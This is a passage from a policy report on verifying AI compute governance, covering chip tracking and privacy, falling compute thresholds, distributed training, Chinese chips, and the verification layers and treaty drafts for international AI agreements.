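Nvidia no longer lets some customers decline its software tool, which makes China's suspicion about tracking harder to dismiss than it was in 2025. The tool still can't alter how a chip works, which is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build kill switches, and China's suspicion about remote shutdown has gained no comparable support.

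Huang did not specify in his testimony what information Nvidia would share. The government would learn little about honest customers from a list of chips that had stopped reporting, but a great deal from a year of each customer's utilisation data.

### Misuse and theft

A government could also use data from these checks to learn which foreign companies were expanding, warn domestic firms early about a rival's plans, or put pressure on a company it disliked. Gloria Z ranks the loss of personal privacy "for the sake of – or under the guise of – AI governance" among the worst possible failures. That danger is greatest if officials read users' conversations to look for misuse, which location checks don't let them do.

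Central records also attract spies. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from US law enforcement. A register linking every advanced chip to a site and a user would be a similar target, since it could show a foreign government where a country's most important computing was.

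Deleting records early reduces what a thief can take, but it also leaves investigators with less evidence. Fleet Intelligence keeps readings for 365 days by default, so an investigator who learned of a diversion 18 months after it happened could not retrieve the readings from that time.

### Duties that already bind providers

Providers already have legal duties to protect much of this data. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people, including a company director's name and often an IP address. A cloud provider may generally process personal data for a customer only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or member-state law requires otherwise. An American export rule alone would not meet that exception. The GDPR doesn't cover a company's total chip use, but the EU's Data Act requires cloud providers to guard non-personal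 data against foreign government access that would conflict with European law.

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars providers that serve the public from giving customer records to the government unless the government uses legal process, the customer consents or another exception applies. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authority. American export law keeps licence applications confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest.

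These duties affect how a check works more than whether it can happen, because a provider can ask for consent in the rental contract and a legislature can create an exception. Cross-border cases are harder. A provider in Frankfurt could face an American demand for customer records that European law restricts, and China has already cited its own data laws when questioning an American supplier.

### Which questions need little disclosure?

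A verifier can answer some questions with very little disclosure, because the answer is short and the evidence doesn't come from the customer's work. For example, a third party could measure how long a chip takes to reply and report only whether the chip was in an approved country. An inspector can use serial numbers to confirm how many chips are at a declared site. A trusted checker could also report whether a customer's ultimate parent was Chinese without passing on the ownership documents, though the checker would have to see them.

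The total amount of computing is harder to verify without revealing other information. A secure meter on the chips could confirm that the total was below a threshold and reveal nothing else. Until chips have such a meter, a bill can provide an upper limit, but a more accurate figure requires detailed readings.

Checking a particular training run still requires somebody to trust another party with secrets. To confirm that a developer used only permitted data, a verifier has to examine the training record and re-run parts of the training. Confidential computing might eventually allow this without exposing the contents, but a large run would need thousands of protected chips working together. The verifier would also still have to rule out undeclared work on the same machines.

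Misuse of an approved model is the hardest to check without invading privacy, because the evidence is the conversation itself. Gloria Z suggests that a filter could send suspicious messages to a second private AI system, which would decide what to do without showing them to staff. This would protect users' privacy, but if the system made a mistake, a user who wanted to appeal might have to show the conversation to a person.

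## Does this oversight still work as models need less compute and more countries make chips?

Oversight of any particular capability through compute weakens over time because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. A compute threshold that covers a dangerous capability in 2026 could miss it by 2028. The biggest developers remain easy to see, since they use far more chips than anyone could hide. China makes AI chips that the United States can't track, but so far these are only a small share of the world's supply.

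### The falling cost of a capability

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. It rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. As it rises, models with a given capability eventually need less compute than a fixed regulatory threshold, so the rule no longer covers them. The regulator can keep lowering the threshold, but the rule then covers far more companies, most of which aren't building anything dangerous.

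*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP in two years (10^26 ÷ 6²). The table shows how many H100s could finish the training run in 100 days at 40% utilisation, and the rent at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour.

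| When | Training FLOP | H100s for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 28,900 | $139 million |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,800 | $23 million |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | 800 | $3.9 million |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | 130 | $640,000 |

Satellites can find the first of these clusters. The third would be too small for them to find reliably, and a modest start-up could afford it.

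### How reliable is the sixfold figure?

Ho and colleagues combined models' scores on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly saving is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

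The result depends heavily on k, which comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models. Two imply yearly savings of fourfold and fivefold, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also assume that the saving is the same for small and large runs, because they had too little data to test this.

Older work found slower progress in image recognition. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated that the compute needed to match a well-known model fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. At that pace, matching a model trained today with 10^26 FLOP would still take 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in two years.

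Developers who follow may save more compute than those who lead. They can use distillation, training a new model on the answers of a stronger one, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60× per Year* argues for a much higher rate of progress among developers reproducing an existing capability, though the discussion there includes reasons to think 60 is too high. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns that some widely quoted estimates concern training a model, while others concern running a finished one.

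A regulator shouldn't assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls exactly sixfold each year. But even if it fell only to a third each year, it would be a ninth of the original amount after two years, which is enough to undermine a fixed compute threshold.

### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the state of the art (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The FLOP count covers later training stages as well as the first, according to a LessWrong discussion (backslashN 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

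California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, but some of the year's best models fell below that threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

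Outsiders had not worked this out from the hardware. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations, the work of some 50,000 H100s. Nesov now guesses 25,000 H100s doing 16-bit operations, which take about twice as long as the 8-bit ones assumed at first. Half the chips at half the speed do a quarter of the operations, so a well-informed outsider was wrong by a factor of about four, even though Anthropic wasn't hiding the chips.

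backslashN calls the news very bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would let researchers publish better algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. That reasoning fails if smaller, unmonitored clusters are enough.

Nesov is less alarmed, because "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests that the first Mythos was about five times larger than earlier models, because it cost about five times as much to use. Nesov adds that if Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and algorithms have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. That is a good reason to think that a small hidden cluster still couldn't match the best models of 2026, but by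 the table above, 800 chips would be enough two years later.

### The dispute over thresholds

The argument over whether to use compute thresholds began well before Anthropic's disclosure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such rules in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argued that it was the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, a regulator can know it before the model exists, and outsiders can check it. A model above the threshold would face safety tests, and the results would determine which precautions it needed.

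Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to work. Hooker cited a model with 8 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, that outperformed an older one with 176 billion. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk.

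The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold and add other measures. They differ mainly on how quickly a threshold goes out of date, and events have supported Hooker's view. There is still a case for using a threshold as a first filter, but 10^26 is now too high for a filter meant to catch the most capable models.

Anthropic has proposed a lower one. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut makes up for

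ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years

of progress, or about 15 months. At threefold a year it would last just over two years. Legislators would have to keep returning to the number, or write a schedule of reductions into the law.

A lower threshold covers smaller companies. At the same illustrative price, renting enough computing capacity for 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million. The investor David Sacks warned in October that a bill Anthropic had drafted would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds.

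Sacks is right about the direction, though adding a second test, such as revenue, can soften the effect. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This exempts start-ups and other small companies from those duties, even if they train a dangerous model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan go further and suggest regulating developers according to features such as their research spending, not the size of any one model.

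Another option is to measure capability more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan calls loss "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*), but sees serious problems with using it as a limit.

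Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, where the developer rewards it for succeeding at tasks. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan adds that a developer can make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished model.

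Unlike compute, loss also can't be estimated from chips, power or cooling equipment, so a verifier would need access to the model and an agreed set of test data. Developers would have to admit outside examiners, and California policy is moving in that direction. The state's November recommendations include independent testing throughout training and deployment, and baseline standards that bind all AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

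### Why the largest users still matter

Better algorithms help everyone, including the developers with the most chips. Konstantin Pilz, Heim and Nicholas Brown describe two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that each developer can do more with the compute it has, so the largest investors tend to reach new capabilities first. Regulators who watch those investors should therefore see a new danger before it spreads.

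Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic reached the frontier without enormous training runs seems to contradict this, but Kaplan also describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers spend it on experiments, on generating training data and on reinforcement learning, and the final model's compute total leaves out most failed experiments. A small developer that knew Anthropic's methods might repeat Anthropic's last run with much less compute than it took to discover those methods.

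Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. With 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, that share is 1.2 to 2.4 million. The 28,900 chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run would be only 1% to 2% of it. A regulator who looks only at the largest run would miss nearly all of such a company's computing, so a threshold on total capacity would stay useful for longer as models need less compute. It would also be easier to check than the size of a single run.

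Serving a model to the public also takes a lot of computing capacity. A company that answers questions for hundreds of millions of people needs more than it can hide, and so does a project that runs huge numbers of AI agents at once. This doesn't apply to a small group that wants one copy of a model to help plan a cyberattack.

Such a group may not need to train a model either. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Watching the largest developers therefore gives governments only about half a year to fix vulnerable software or prepare other defences, and it doesn't keep the capability from spreading.

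### Training spread across many sites

Oversight of individual buildings assumes that a large training run happens in one place. Barnett and Scher think rivals can easily observe AI projects as long as frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they add that this could change. Developers have already begun to spread training across sites, partly because a single site cannot always supply enough power. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and in 2025 Microsoft linked its Fairwater site in Wisconsin to another in Atlanta with a dedicated network.

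The companies that spread a training run across data centres link them with expensive private fibre. Using the ordinary internet instead is harder because chips in a normal cluster exchange results about once a second. For a model with 72 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers, each full exchange is 72 gigabytes, which takes almost ten minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

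In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each group of chips works alone for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their results. In small experiments with eight groups, it produced an equally good model with 500 times less communication. If the groups in the example above exchanged results every three hours, the ten-minute transfer would waste only about 5% of their time.

The company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. In March 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported a much larger run over the internet, open to anyone who wanted to contribute chips. A standard approximation gives the size of each run:

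training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the short pieces of text that the model learns from. INTELLECT-1 learned from a trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Covenant-72B learned from 1.1 trillion, which gives 4.8 × 10^23.

Training Covenant-72B took only about a two-hundredth of 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, that will be roughly enough in three years to match what 10^26 FLOP can achieve today. Falling requirements and better distributed training reinforce each other, because both make a run easier to divide among sites too small to notice.

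Someone could also use ordinary gaming cards, but this is less worrying because they would have to buy, power and coordinate so many. A high-end card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 does about a sixth as many operations per second as an H100. Replacing the 800 H100s in the table's two-year figure would therefore take about 4,800 cards, before allowing for their smaller memory and slower connections.

Operators can easily avoid a rule that applies to each building separately by splitting a training run across sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days needs about 2,900 H100s, which an operator could divide among three sites of fewer than 1,000 each. Regulators can respond by adding up an operator's capacity across sites, as the November remote-access rule does for "linked data centers", and a chip registry would work wherever the chips were. An open project like Covenant-72B has many unrelated contributors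 and no single operator to regulate, but it isn't secret. Splitting a covert project would make each site harder to detect, but the project could still be discovered because it would need several hidden sites instead of one, with more purchases, more staff and more chances for somebody to talk.

### Chips from China

Huawei is the main company building an alternative to the supply chain that most of these checks rely on. Epoch AI estimates that the Horinger site took about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which implies total sales of about 950,000 chips. That is around 730,000 H100-equivalents, or less than 4% of the H100-equivalents all companies had sold by the end of 2025.

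Other evidence points to lower production. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025. At that pace, it would have made about half of Epoch AI's total by the end of March. The difference matters little for the comparison with Nvidia, but it amounts to several hundred thousand chips, far more than a verifier could leave unaccounted for.

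Some of Huawei's supply also came from factories outside China. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, for companies acting on Huawei's behalf. Each 910C chip contains two dies, so that stock could have supplied a million chips. As the stock runs out, Huawei's output will depend on SMIC, which has no EUV machines, and on high-bandwidth memory, for which Huawei has announced its own design.

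China is also trying to build its own EUV machines. According to a Reuters investigation from December 2025, engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype that could produce extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so Huawei has to increase the computing power it sells at the same rate to keep its share.

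New chip factories elsewhere affect oversight less. Japan's Rapidus, for example, plans to mass-produce advanced chips from 2027, but it relies on ASML's machines and is subject to a government allied with the United States.

Even a small supply of chips is useful if software runs well on them, and the main test of this is China's DeepSeek. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference. When DeepSeek released its V4 models in April 2026, it said it expected to cut the price of the larger one sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems became available in volume later that year.

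It makes sense for Chinese companies to switch inference to Huawei chips before training, because inference needs fewer chips to work together, so slow links and occasional faults do less damage. Switching inference also frees Nvidia chips for training. An export rule that limits only American chips therefore loses some of its effect on training even if no Chinese company ever trains a large model on Huawei hardware.

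BIS warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could break American export rules, because companies had probably used American technology to make them. Those rules would be harder to enforce inside China. Nvidia's monitoring tool doesn't run on Huawei's chips, and Congress can't make Huawei answer a location check.

Checks made from outside a site work regardless of who made the chips, as the analysis of Horinger showed. Huawei's chips are less energy-efficient, which makes sites that use them easier to spot. Power meters, traffic recorders and re-run training segments could also work with Huawei's chips, though engineers would have to adapt the tests to the new hardware. These three methods need access to the site, as would an exact count of Huawei's chips. Only China's government could order its factories to provide that count.

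## Could rival states rely on these checks in an agreement?

Rival states could not yet rely on these checks to enforce a limit on AI training. If they admitted each other's inspectors, they could start counting chips at declared sites almost immediately. But they have no tested way to verify what those chips compute or to show that no other chips exist. Researchers who have studied the problem think a few years of serious work could make computing in known data centres verifiable. No government has publicly agreed to let a rival check what its chips compute.

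### When the prover is a state

A company that tries to deceive a regulator could be exposed by its suppliers, its cloud provider or its own government, but a state can order all of them to help. Baker and colleagues consider the case where chip designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users all work together against the verifier. This rules out many of the usual ways of getting reliable evidence, because they depend on trusting at least one of these parties. For example, a cloud company's bills are good evidence about a customer, but poor evidence about a government that can tell the company what to write on them.

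Either side may also distrust the other's chips. American officials would have little reason to believe a report signed by a Huawei chip, and China has already questioned Nvidia about backdoors. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it. A verifier could take apart a random sample but could not fully check the chips that stay in use.

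States also have secrets they value more than any agreement. Harack and colleagues describe a trade-off between transparency and security, because evidence of compliance can also reveal a country's weaknesses to an enemy. Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would expose the organisation that protected his regime. Armies and intelligence agencies that depend on AI chips will not want rivals to know where all of them are. Harack and colleagues want researchers to explore the idea of a data centre in a container. Inspectors would examine it and fit monitoring equipment before its owner moved it to a secret location. The verifier could then check the work done on the chips without knowing where they were.

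The hardest thing for a state to prove is that it has no secret AI project. It can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no demonstration can show that a project doesn't exist. A verifier can limit how large a secret project could be by accounting for as many chips as possible. Suppose sales records show that a country received a million H100s, and inspectors find 980,000 of them. The missing 20,000 could still complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks.

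### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues' answer is to use several kinds of evidence, so that a cheat has to defeat all of them. A verifier needs to confirm four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that the known clusters did no other large job, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. Baker and colleagues call a set of similar methods that could confirm all four a "layer", and they identify six:

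1. Security features inside the chips would log and sign a record of the work. They offer the most complete view, but the verifier has to trust the chips.
2. Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared job. Some versions would fit existing clusters, but not the strongest.
3. Sensors would measure power use and other physical signals, while trusted computers re-ran parts of the declared work. This also suits existing chips but leaves a larger margin of error.
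4. Whistleblower programmes would let employees see some of what their employer had declared and meet the verifier regularly in person.
5. Interviews might reveal a violation through inconsistencies between employees' accounts.
6. National intelligence agencies would use informants, intercepted communications and hacking, which don't require the other side's consent.

The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. They work best against large projects, and AI development has involved many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, and Google's paper on Gemini listed 1,254. A government could instead choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely. Baker and colleagues also warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

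In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and point to strong precedents. But Harack and colleagues consider them too unreliable to support an agreement by themselves. For the United States and China, the more cautious view seems right. An engineer in either country who told the other's inspectors about a secret military project could be prosecuted for espionage, unless the agreement changed the law and the government respected the change.

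The six layers also provide less protection if the same secrecy measures defeat several of them. Suppose each of the three human layers has a 50% chance of exposing a hidden project. The project escapes all three 12.5% of the time if they fail independently, but 50% of the time if keeping the team small and closely watched makes them fail together.

Extra evidence about declared data centres doesn't help a verifier catch violations at hidden ones. If a verifier would catch 95% of violations at declared sites but only 30% at hidden sites, a state that wanted to cheat would do better to use a hidden site. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part.

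### Time, cost and confidence

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume pessimistic conditions, in which developers can easily spread training across small sites, algorithms may improve quickly, and the agreement has to cover secret military and intelligence work. An agreement to pool resources for a shared AI project would be much easier, and states could already verify it. Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain difficult to verify even after five years.

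Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy monitoring devices outside AI chips in as little as several months, because the devices can be simple and made in older factories that both sides could oversee. New features inside the chips would take several years to spread. The estimate of several months looks optimistic, since Harack and colleagues also leave open how difficult and costly it would be to install network devices at scale, and how long it would take. A year later, the recording gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues was still a software simulation.

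Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately. One version of FlexHEG, the secure processor attached to an AI chip, could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years. But they say the vast majority of the methods they reviewed need years of research.

One of their preferred methods resembles the fixed set. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. If each chip produced 2,000 tokens a second, at four bytes per token, the group would need to send out only about a megabyte a second. A training run across several groups would have to exchange far more data. At a megabyte a second, sending one full update for a model with 72 billion 8-bit parameters would take about 20 hours. Inspectors would need to check the cables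 but not the code. Training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective, and Scher and Thiergart count progress in distributed training among the main obstacles to verification.

| Study | Soonest measures | Slower measures | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Chip features, network taps and sensors, with no date given | States could become confident if research makes significant progress |
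| Harack and colleagues | Devices outside the chips, perhaps within months | New chip features, in several years | Rules on data-centre computing are verifiable after five years of serious effort |
| Scher and Thiergart | Physical inspections, immediately | One FlexHEG design in under two years, most other methods in years | Many agreements are probably feasible even if needed very soon, given political will |

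The studies differ most on the security features already in AI chips. Harack and colleagues think these features could allow checks to start quickly on an important share of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues expect a capable state to defeat the current versions, and they have the stronger evidence. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024. The studies' broad agreement is less independent than it looks, because Miles Brundage worked on both Baker's and Harack's, and Aaron Scher worked on both Harack's and the one with Thiergart.

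None of the three estimates the total cost of verification. As an illustration, Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Devices that fit existing chips would avoid that expense, but precise measurements might need one device per chip, which would mean millions of devices. Research funding suggests that the five years of serious effort had barely begun. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2–10 million for chip-based mechanisms announced in 2025.

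### What the treaty drafts would require

Several groups have written or outlined treaties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is much more detailed. This draft, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers also proposed the "Off Switch", would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors could examine the code and data but not take any away.

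The draft agreement would give countries 120 days to find every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. This threshold is based on the limits on training. At 50% utilisation with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Small groups of chips could therefore stay unmonitored without making a forbidden training run practical, unless someone combined them. The draft counts separate chips as one cluster if their owner networks them for the same job, but inspectors would have to discover the connection.

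Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column of the table shows the size a hidden cluster would need to reach the banned level in 100 days at 40% utilisation.

| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Monitoring or licensing above (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach the ban in 100 days |
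|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | 290 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | Not specified | 2,900 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 289,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 289,000 |

A ban at 10^27 is by far the easiest to verify. A site with 289,000 H100s would be among the largest in the world, so satellite images, permits and sales records would probably reveal it. Splitting the run between sites would still require several big ones. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a tenth of that computation to train, so the ban would have allowed them. These two proposals rely on licences to control such models, and enforcing a licence rule at 10^25 means finding clusters of about 2,900 chips.

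Miotti and colleagues would also limit computing speed to 10^19 FLOP per second, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20, or roughly 100,000. At the lower limit and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^27 FLOP would take about eight years, so the limit on speed would constrain developers long before the limit on total computing did. The speed limit would also be easier to check, because inspectors could count the chips without knowing what they had computed.

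A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would cover far more of today's models, including DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. But a site with 290 H100s looks like an ordinary commercial building from the outside, so the verifier would need records of individual chips, searches on the ground and informants. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Baker and colleagues set out to verify the use of thousands of chips for several months, so the limit Scher and colleagues propose would also require detecting smaller operations.

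A high threshold would not avoid this problem for long. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^27 FLOP to train today will take 10^24 in just under four years. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose banning research into more efficient training, training across scattered sites and better AI chips. They call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but consider them necessary here. To check compliance, the two powers would interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Even so, a research ban would be harder to verify than a chip count, since researchers can work out a better algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips.

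Scher and colleagues expect it to take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a state that feared being caught, then one to two years to modify existing chips or about four to produce enough new ones. Until then, inspectors would need continuous access to every monitored site, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. Sensitive military sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, although Scher and colleagues accept that other countries might think this unfair.

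The draft's decision-making rules could also be an obstacle. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, and its decisions to act require consensus. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, unless another article overrides that rule. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it.

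### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile states will sometimes admit each other's inspectors. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain former missile factories for 13 years. They could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them, but not enter the factories. The 1991 START treaty led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years, and the two sides shared data from missile tests. Scher and colleagues add that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

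These arrangements took decades to develop, and states mostly limited what they could already check. Harack and colleagues point out that before the INF Treaty, countries verified nuclear agreements without entering each other's territory, using tools such as satellites. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty capping underground tests at 150 kilotons, but it did not take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on better verification. An AI agreement that followed this pattern would limit large data centres and chip sales long before it limited workloads.

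Limits on AI are harder to verify than limits on missiles or nuclear material. A missile has one purpose, but the same chips can train a forbidden model one week and forecast the weather the next. The IAEA faces a similar problem with civilian reactors, but its inspectors can measure the radiation from nuclear material, while a finished computation may leave no trace except records that the owner controls. The computation needed to reach a given AI capability also shrinks sixfold a year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. Inspections also create a risk of theft that missile inspections don't, because the weights of a leading AI model fit on a portable drive.

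Nuclear treaties could also tolerate small errors. START allowed each side 6,000 deployed warheads, so a few hidden ones would not have changed the balance of power. Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building a superintelligent AI even once, which leaves almost no room for a missed cluster. Nuclear agreements have fallen well short of that standard, since India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedent shows such measures are possible but does not show that they would work for AI.

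### The political position at the end of 2026

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. In 2023, he had supported an international AI body similar to the IAEA. The 2026 call doesn't bind any government, and a successor will have to pursue it because his term ends on 31 December.

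The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have not joined even a weaker commitment, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the Call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Ten days after the signing, President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

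Existing checks don't let a foreign state inspect workloads. The US conditions for selling chips to China require information about who will use the chips remotely and restrict some uses, but they don't give American inspectors access to the computations. The UK AI Security Institute has tested the privacy technology that such access would need, in a pilot of confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Participation was voluntary, and the pilot did not test the technology against a rival government.

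Guterres's deadline would fall in November 2027, but Harack and colleagues' five years would end in January 2032 if serious work on verification began in January 2027. A framework agreed on Guterres's schedule would therefore have to start with simpler measures, such as declarations of large data centres, visits to count chips and protected channels for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues also propose building up to their full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. Governments can make later inspections easier without waiting for a treaty. Harack and colleagues advise them to keep AI data centres away from advanced military equipment, so that foreign inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.
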